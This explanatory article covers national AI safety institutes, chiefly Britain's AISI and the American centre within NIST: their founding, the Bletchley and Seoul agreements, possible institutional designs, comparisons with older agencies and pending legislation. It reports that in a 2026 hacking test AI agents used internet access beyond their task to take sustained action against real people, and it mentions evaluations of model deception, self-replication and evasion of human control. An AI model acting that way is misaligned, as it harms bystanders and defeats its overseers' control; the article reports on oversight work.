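# National AI safety and security institutes

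## What the institutes are and how they began

An AI safety institute is a small technical body that a national government sets up to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within days of each other in the autumn of 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one. Typically, a company shares a new model with the institute, often before release. Its researchers measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking or biology, try to break the protections around it, and report to ministers, to the company and sometimes to the public. Some institutes do little testing themselves and mostly write guidance or fund research elsewhere.

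The official names vary and keep changing. The British body, AISI for short, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one has been renamed twice.

### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

The institutes mainly study frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In 2023 these were chiefly large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which companies train on huge amounts of text and other data. The category has no clear boundary. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for AISI, acknowledges that the term is disputed and uses it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. The paper also includes narrow systems, built for one specific task, in AISI's scope where the potential for harm is high.

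The US government needed a firmer definition because it planned to base a reporting requirement on it. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation model". The order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, works across many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts to shape the model's answers). The model must also perform well at dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

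A model's specifications don't show whether it has those abilities, so the order used computing power as a temporary test. Companies had to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the level covered by a separate reporting rule in the order, would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach the higher figure. This is a crude filter because it only picks out expensive models, and someone still has to find out whether such a model can help a person build a weapon.

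Evaluations are meant to find that out. The UK government's founding paper defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. AISI's early evaluations were to cover abilities that help malicious users, for example in cybercrime or chemistry; effects on society such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy; the strength of a system's own protections; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, including deceiving human operators and self-replication. Part of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws.

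If a model completes a task in testing, it has the ability to do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools, and a more skilled user might succeed. Ministers knew of this problem in 2023, when they listed cases where evaluators underestimate a system among AISI's research topics. They also said that AISI would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one.

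Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer (a company that trains advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) may train its model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. In 2023 the British government judged that these measures would not stop a determined attacker, who could break the safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. The American order reflected a similar view, since its definition covered a model even if the developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. Testers therefore want to know both what a model could do without safeguards and how much effort it takes to get past them.

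### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In June 2023 the British science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. The figure comes from Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom ministers had just put in charge of the Frontier AI Taskforce, in its first progress report (2023). The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in the field and had paused a doctorate to join. Hogarth also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said that May that no one in government could get the technology right. The report was also a recruiting advertisement, so Hogarth had reason to make the starting point look bad. Even so, a ministry with one specialist could not check developers' claims about their own models.

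The prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

The claim about who was testing went too far. Seven weeks earlier, Hogarth had announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems before release. The founding paper, published a week after the speech, was more careful and is harder to dispute. It said that few private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems, that large companies did most of that work internally, that there was no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. This points to a problem the homework slogan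 leaves out, since a government team that depends on companies' promises for access to their models is in much the same position as an invited non-profit.

National security was a better reason for the government to do the work itself. Testers need to know how to make a weapon to judge whether a model's answer about it is correct and useful, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government wrote that only governments can run such evaluations. But this argument applies only to some risks. It isn't a reason for officials rather than academics to measure bias or persuasion, both of which ministers put on AISI's list.

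Another reason Sunak gave was that governments could not write sensible rules for something they did not yet fully understand, so the UK would build expertise before regulating. A sceptic could take this as a way of delaying legislation, but at the close of the summit a week later, Sunak said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, Bracknell News reported.

### The Taskforce, April to October 2023

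The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million on 24 April 2023. Foundation models are broadly trained, general-purpose models, and the taskforce was modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, its aims were "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption, and the first pilots in public services were to start within six months. The money was for foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, on top of about £900 million already set aside for computing power. Safety testing was not the taskforce's original purpose, but safety was already part of the plan, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

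By June the emphasis had moved towards safety. Ministers were planning an international summit on AI safety for later in the year, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, made safety research before the summit a key focus. It also reported that companies had committed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to models.

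On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. In a progress report published the same day, Hogarth wrote that in eleven weeks the ministry had gone from one researcher with three years of frontier experience to a team with more than fifty years combined, drawn from DeepMind, Microsoft and safety non-profits such as Redwood Research. Years of experience are an odd measure of state capacity, but the government now had people who could work on the models directly.

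When AISI replaced the Taskforce in November, it took over the research team and the safety work. The ministry kept the other parts of the mission, which were finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability. The change from a programme for adopting AI to an organisation for testing it took about six months.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its best-known product is the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on managing AI risk issued on the first day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed the declaration (Hughes, 2023, *UK AI Safety Summit*).

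On the second day, a smaller group reached the agreement that matters for the institutes. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list, although Sunak had invited it to the summit. Ten companies took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

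The participants accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders also evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, with national security and public safety among the priorities. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and, where safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be used.

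A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies. The statement itself is softer, with governments that "plan" to invest "depending on their circumstances". The arrangement was voluntary. The statement does not require companies to hand over models or delay releases, and it does not specify what should happen if a test goes badly.

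The statement ties a government's role in external evaluation to models developed within its own borders. Eight of the ten companies in the session were American, so most of the work fell to the US government, which had only just announced a body to do it.

### Two launches, two starting points

AISI opened on 2 November, the last day of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said that Hogarth would remain chair and announced partnerships with the new US institute and with Singapore. AISI's first job was to have tests ready before the next generation of models came out in 2024. The Taskforce had given it a head start, and in a progress report the following winter, when the team was almost eight months old, AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating models before their developers release them.

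The United States, by contrast, started with a list of duties and no team. Executive Order 14110 assigned tasks to the Department of Commerce, to be carried out through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Within 270 days, by late July 2024, NIST had to produce guidelines for developing safe AI systems and procedures for red-teaming them. It also had to start work on benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Under the order's reporting duty, companies above the computing threshold had to give the government the results of their red-team tests, which had to follow NIST's guidance once it existed.

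Those provisions assign the work to NIST and do not mention an institute. The US Department of Commerce announced one a few days later, in the week of the summit. Its *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body inside NIST that would help the department carry out its duties under the order, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models.

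The US institute hired staff more slowly than the UK's. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director in February 2024. In April she put Paul Christiano in charge of testing frontier models, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which ARC Evals grew, and sat on the UK Taskforce's advisory board. Very few people knew how to do this work in 2023, so both governments drew on the same small group.

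On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had given the institute its first tasks (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The institute continued within NIST under new names.

### Seoul and the spread of the model

The next summit was held in South Korea in May 2024. By then Japan and Singapore had also founded institutes, and the European Union had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted. On 21 May, the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

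The signatories praised the creation of public or government-backed institutions that work on "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The "and/or" meant that a government could join with a body that wrote guidance and never tested a model, which partly explains why the institutes differ so much. The statement also contains less than the Bletchley text about holding developers to account. It refers to "commercially and publicly available" systems, leaves out testing before release, and concentrates on shared science: common methods, joint data sets, and the exchange of information about models and incidents. Its most concrete item was an ambition to form an international network, which the members launched that November.

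South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have since set up bodies of their own. The two founding institutes have changed their names. AISI also moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, when the government broke up the science ministry in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. NIST now calls the American body the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

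| Country | Name at founding | Name in December 2026 | Host in December 2026 | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | 2023 |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 |

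## Evaluator, regulator, laboratory or standards body

The Seoul statement covered bodies that do research, testing or guidance, which are quite different jobs. A government can choose from four designs. An evaluator tests particular models and reports what it finds. A regulator sets requirements and can act against a company that breaks them. A laboratory studies how to measure AI systems and make them safer. A standards body writes down how to do such work so that everyone does it the same way. Most institutes combine two or three of these designs, but each needs different kinds of law and staff and fails in different ways.

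### What each design needs and how it fails

An evaluator needs models to test, preferably some weeks before release, and computing power. It also needs engineers good enough for the developers to want to hire them, because weak testers underestimate what models can do. To test for dangers involving weapons and hacking, it needs knowledge that governments keep secret. Its findings are about a particular model and go to the developer and to ministers, but only sometimes to the public. An evaluator doesn't need a law, because a minister can set one up and companies can agree to cooperate, which is how AISI works. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models.

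Evaluators fail if they lose access to models or if new models become too capable for their tests. Their tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. The testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and restarted most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

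A regulator uses companies' filings, incident reports and inspections to make binding decisions, such as granting licences, imposing fines and ordering recalls. It needs legislation to give it these powers, and its rules have to be specific enough for a court to tell whether a company has complied. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national regimes partly on how specific their rules are, on a scale from no specific safety standards to comprehensive and highly detailed ones. A regulator needs lawyers and inspectors as well as engineers. It can fail if its rules go out of date, if its staff can't check what companies send them, or if it is captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is meant to scrutinise.

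The EU AI Office comes closest to the regulator model, since it enforces the EU's AI Act, as CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes. An American proposal, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have a federal regulator set safety standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research. Once set, the standards could never be lowered, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The research organisation RAND sets out three alternatives to government-enforced standards: a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with technical help from the government.

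A laboratory needs computing power, researchers, a budget, and pay rules flexible enough to hire scientists. It needs little other legislation, and can do much of its work on models already released. It produces papers, methods and tools, such as Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. It typically fails by producing good research that has no bearing on any decision a minister has to take. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that free public tools such as Inspect can outlast the institution that made them, but offer only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

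A standards body turns technical drafts, industry practice and public comments into guidelines and test procedures. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) separates two stages of this work. Developing a standard means identifying good practice and writing it up, while setting one means making that text a rule that people follow and the state often enforces. A body that only develops standards needs a mandate to bring people together and a reputation for neutrality, but it doesn't need power over companies. Its staff have to be patient drafters as well as technical experts.

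Standards bodies are slow because they have to consult widely, and slow work suits AI poorly. Hersey (2025) reported in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that AISI's director had warned in March 2025 against expecting mature standards for current AI applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. Fort (2024) is more hopeful. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, she argues that institutes have the technical staff, international mandate and convening power that this work needs. She compares three groups that could do it: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration; the United States and China, possibly joined by other signatories; and a group open to the whole world.

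### Where the British and American bodies fit

Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI. Their functions were research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were part of all three functions. None had regulatory powers, a complicated bureaucracy or responsibility for everything to do with AI. The typology is useful, but the researchers picked the three institutes partly because they were alike, and two of them had published little at the time. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written the same year, reports on a workshop that produced a much wider list of things an institute might do.

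The UK's AISI began as an evaluator with a laboratory attached. In 2024 it was the only first-wave institute that had published substantial work on evaluations. The UK left setting standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The government wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, and ministers have kept to that position. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A second minister gave much the same answer in April 2026 and described AISI's job as building an evidence base for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

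The US centre is better described as a standards body that also runs evaluations. NIST has written technical standards for over a century, and one of the centre's first products, in July 2024, was draft guidance on managing the risk of misuse. The centre then had about a dozen staff and detailed plans for testing, but had not published an account of any tests. On 24 November 2026 it was again asking for public comments on draft guidance, this time on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gets from using an AI system (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

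The centre continued to issue guidance despite its own difficulties. Two weeks earlier, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) had described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). Nor is the centre backed by a regulator for frontier models. The joint commitment on frontier AI that the White House and several leading companies released in October 2026 is voluntary, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

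The AI Security Institute (AISI) moved towards standards work on 12 October 2026, when it announced a programme to develop technical best practice with the companies that build frontier models. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had told the UN General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the old approach needed adding to because AI progress had outrun several practices for managing risk and some risks were now appearing during development. Pre-deployment evaluation can come too late for those risks, because an AI agent that a company is using internally can cause harm before there is anything to release.

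AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and that the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards. In Araujo and colleagues' terms, it will develop standards and leave others to set them. Without a law, AISI can go little further. Developers can ignore best practice, but a future regulator or court could at least measure them against it.

### Should the tester also make the rules?

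The main reason for keeping testing and regulation apart is that a company has more incentive to show an unfinished model, and its own worrying results, to people who can't fine it. AISI's director said at the same March 2025 event that developers shared their models because they wanted to learn about dangers in their own software. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits this trust with giving AISI more access before release than any other independent body had achieved. AISI can also act as a go-between, because competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other about safety.

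A body that makes legally binding decisions needs procedures to make them fair, such as hearings, written reasons and appeals. Araujo and colleagues think the first institutes stayed quick because they could not make such decisions, and so avoided the paperwork and some of the politics. They also think the institutes' focus on technical work helped attract well-known researchers, who might be less keen to spend their time on enforcement cases.

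Goodwill isn't the only reason companies cooperate, which weakens the argument from candour. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused risked tougher enforcement later. If so, voluntary testing depends partly on the threat of compulsion. They also report a concern that voluntary cooperation reduces support for regulation, which would gradually weaken that threat. Companies also don't always get to decide whether to give access. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI waited 17 days to get its access back.

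The case against separation is that the findings may have no consequences. Institutes cannot put conditions on a model's deployment or order a recall. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) identifies a gap between the science of evaluation and sector regulators, who have real powers but only over matters such as medical devices or discrimination in hiring. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

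Ministers can reply that the findings already have effects. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says they inform daily contact with companies and decisions about deployment, and strengthen safeguards. This is plausible, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But companies have their own reasons to fix a flaw once they know about it. The voluntary system is tested when AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer, who makes the decision, disagrees.

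A better reply is that another body can impose consequences when an institute finds a problem. Araujo and colleagues lean towards having the institute advise a separate regulator, although they accept that putting the experts and the powers in one agency could produce technically sounder rules. The UK, however, has no separate regulator for frontier models. Its regulation at the point of use covers a bank or a hospital that buys an AI system, but does little about someone who uses a general-purpose model at home to plan an attack.

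The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent regulator built on AISI. The Commons committee left AISI's future form more open. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment, and argued that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. On that view, AISI could remain a tester if ministers had the power to act on its findings.

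### Five older agencies

Governments have faced this choice before, in transport, medicine and computer security.

| Agency | Founding law | Powers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Department of Transportation Act 1966; independent under an act of 1974 | Can subpoena evidence; cannot regulate | About 400 in the early 2020s |
| NIST | Act of 1901 creating the National Bureau of Standards; renamed in 1988 | Publishes standards; cannot enforce them on industry | About 3,400 in the early 2020s |
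| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | None of its own; part of GCHQ, whose functions are in the Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Advises and helps with incidents; cannot fine | About 700 at its launch in 2016 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Pure Food and Drugs Act 1906; Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act 1938 | Must approve new drugs before sale | About 18,000 in the early 2020s |
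| US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Technology Assessment Act 1972 | Reported to Congress; could make no rules | About 140 at its closure in 1995 |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best example for people who want testing and regulation kept apart. It investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, then makes recommendations that other agencies and companies may reject. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because a proper investigation might have to criticise the department. Airlines and manufacturers lend it their engineers during an investigation, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from being frank. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue for the same separation in AI, because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports and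 regulators tend to politicise them.

By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. Some took a very long time. Around 1970, the NTSB first called for automatic controls to prevent train collisions. Congress made them compulsory on main lines in 2008, after a crash in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

The NTSB can demand evidence, and the Federal Aviation Administration can turn its findings into rules. The NTSB's record therefore supports having a tester without regulatory powers, as long as the law guarantees access and another agency can act on the findings. AISI has no guaranteed access, and no other agency can act on what it finds. The comparison also fails on timing, because crash investigators have wreckage and a definite event to explain, while an AI institute usually tries to predict harm from a model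 that nobody outside the company has used.

NIST's record shows that voluntary standards can be widely adopted. Many companies adopted the Cybersecurity Framework it published as optional guidance in 2014, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Its 2001 encryption standard, chosen through an open international competition, is used worldwide. Its worst episode came from its ties to the National Security Agency, which had helped design a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006. NIST dropped the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions of a deliberate back door. A standards body has little to offer without a reputation for neutrality, which is why the White House's contacts with the US centre matter.

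After the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress gave NIST's building investigators the power to subpoena evidence, modeled on that of the National Transportation Safety Board, so compulsory access would not be new for an American standards body. Encryption is easier to standardize than AI, however. Cryptographers can state precisely what a cipher has to do, and NIST's competition to choose an encryption standard took four years, during which AI developers would now release several generations of models.

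The NCSC is a technical authority inside GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations and helps them recover from attacks, but leaves enforcement to regulators such as Ofcom. In its early years it ran a service to take down fraudulent websites, and by its own figures the UK's share of global phishing fell from over 5 per cent in mid-2016 to about 3 per cent by late 2017. Being part of GCHQ gives it access to secret intelligence and experienced staff. But GCHQ also exploits software flaws, so outsiders have to trust it to decide properly which ones to disclose.

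Britain's dealings with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei closely resemble AI testing. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board that oversaw the work. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. Ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020, after American sanctions had changed the NCSC's assessment, and in 2021 Parliament passed a law giving the government powers over such suppliers. The expert findings mattered, but outside pressure and then legislation settled the question. The government could also give orders to British phone networks. It lacks that advantage with AI, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and anyone can download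 those with openly published weights.

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until it approves it, which is the kind of power that critics of AISI most want. Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people. At first a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency didn't object in time. A 1962 law required proof that drugs work and made the FDA's explicit approval a condition of sale. Thalidomide illustrates the case for requiring approval. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Reviews take time, and since 1992 companies have paid fees to fund faster ones, which has led to complaints that the industry has captured the agency. Reviews can also miss dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller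 Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

The FDA mostly reviews trials that companies run, whereas AISI runs its own tests and has no say over release. A drug also has a fixed composition and a short list of approved uses, so a trial can measure whether it works for them. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Approval before sale would also miss harm that occurs inside the company, and a recall would not bring back weights already downloaded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of such comparisons, found that researchers who study the nuclear and aviation regulators tend to recommend adapting those regulatory approaches instead of copying them.

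OTA had the least power of the five. It wrote studies of science and technology for Congress under a board of twelve legislators, half from each party, and published about 750 reports. One, on lie detectors, contributed to a 1988 law that stopped most private employers from using them. Another, a 1984 paper that cast doubt on plans for missile defence, annoyed supporters of President Reagan. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut off OTA's funding, saving roughly $20 million a year. OTA closed in September 1995, though the act that created it is still in force.

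A founding law therefore does little to protect an advisory body whose budget depends on politicians who don't value its advice. But OTA did desk research for legislators and never handled a company's secret product. AISI's customers include security officials and AI developers, who would notice if it closed.

### A plan to build an industry around AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing on 17 November 2026, accept that AISI can no longer count on early access to models and suggest other ways for it to be useful. Their main proposal is that AISI should anchor a British assurance industry of testers, auditors and certifiers who check that AI systems do what their makers claim. In a 2025 roadmap, the government estimated that the industry could reach almost £20 billion a year by 2030 if ministers take the right steps. That forecast looks very optimistic, since the industry currently provides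 about 12,500 jobs and adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy.

The plan begins with Inspect, which several national institutes and independent evaluators already use. With steady government support, it could become the industry's standard tool, which would cut costs for new firms. AISI would then help public buyers set testing requirements, especially in critical infrastructure, where the UK may want domestic firms to do the checking. The UK Accreditation Service, which vouches for the competence of testing and certification bodies, could certify qualifying firms. AISI and ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, would also lead research on verifying AI systems and on identifying and tracing AI agents.

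The plan's strength is that a government can require tests as a condition of purchase, without passing an AI law. RAND's option of authorising developers for federal use relies on the same leverage. But this leverage works only on companies that want the contract, and a contract for a power station's software does not cover what the developer releases to everyone else.

The wider assurance market also has a problem with independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This overstates the case, because government institutes also evaluate AI, but a tester who wants repeat business does have a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*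 (2026) finds that companies are rushing to sign agreements with their preferred evaluators before anyone has settled who should pay them and what access they need.

AISI would have its own conflict of interest if it set the requirements, supplied the software and helped British firms win the work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promoting the industry had weakened its regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't discuss this risk when they argue for AISI's role in the market. They concede that the role goes beyond AISI's current remit as a security research body and would require a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, for example by making AISI a research funder, although it already awards grants.

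## Legal footing and powers

AISI could take on a role in the assurance market without an act of Parliament because it has no statutory footing, meaning that no act establishes it or sets out its duties or powers. It is a directorate, or division, of a ministry and has no separate legal existence. Ministers created, renamed and moved it by their own decision, and they could close it the same way.

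A basis in law doesn't necessarily give an institute power over companies. South Korea's institute appears in an act of parliament but can't order a developer to do anything. A government can also force a model off the market without giving its institute any powers, as the United States did in June 2026.

### Britain's promised bill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give AISI a right to see models. The Labour Party promised AI legislation before it won the July 2024 election. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing. The manifesto then pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

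The promise weakened as soon as Labour took office. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". They listed no AI bill, and Bird & Bird found nothing in the briefing notes about what one might contain. In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would come within the next year. He said it would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would have made it somewhat more independent of ministers. By June 2025 he had delayed the bill to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright.

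That bill has not appeared. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plans for further regulation of AI. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), noted that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors. The closest measure to an AI law is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products in regulatory "sandboxes", where ministers temporarily relax existing rules. Ministers can still introduce a bill that the King's Speech left out, but as of early December 2026 AISI had gained no legal powers since it opened.

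It is unclear how much a British access law would achieve. Parliament could fine a company that sells its models in the UK and refuses to let AISI test them, but the company could release the model elsewhere first. The law would also be harder to apply to a model still in development on American servers. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI, a British legal duty would have left them with contradictory instructions from two governments, and they would probably have followed the American one. A law would be more useful in more routine disputes, such as when a developer gives AISI three days with a model and AISI needs three weeks.

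### The US centre and the bills to codify it

The US centre also lacks a founding act. It relies on NIST's general authority from Congress to do measurement research, publish voluntary standards and work with companies. A 2020 act extended that authority to AI. The authority is enough to test a model that a developer offers, or any model whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which the centre assessed in 2026.

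The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has no legal power to demand anything from AI developers. According to NIST, it arranges "voluntary agreements" with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which fits poorly with its supporters' hope that it will become the basis of a regulatory system.

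Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to establish the centre in law, and most of their bills would have kept its work voluntary. That year the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, but the bill went no further. MeriTalk reported that two senators from each party reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. The new version, S. 3952, would have the centre write voluntary guidelines and help build a field of outside evaluators. In September, PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced.

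Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center's director could run classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, would take part in any White House process on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The draft expressly denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and the whole section would expire after five years.

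The draft's confidentiality clause could matter more than the denial of powers. A company's information would stay secret unless the company agreed to publish it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. A developer would have little reason to hide a bad result from the centre, but a regulator might be unable to act on a danger the centre already knew about. The clause covers information that companies provide, and the draft leaves unclear whether that includes what the centre discovers by testing a model a company has lent it.

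The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June without settling how much money the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the draft's limit of 15 specialists hired outside the normal civil service rules. The committee vote is the last step listed in the American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

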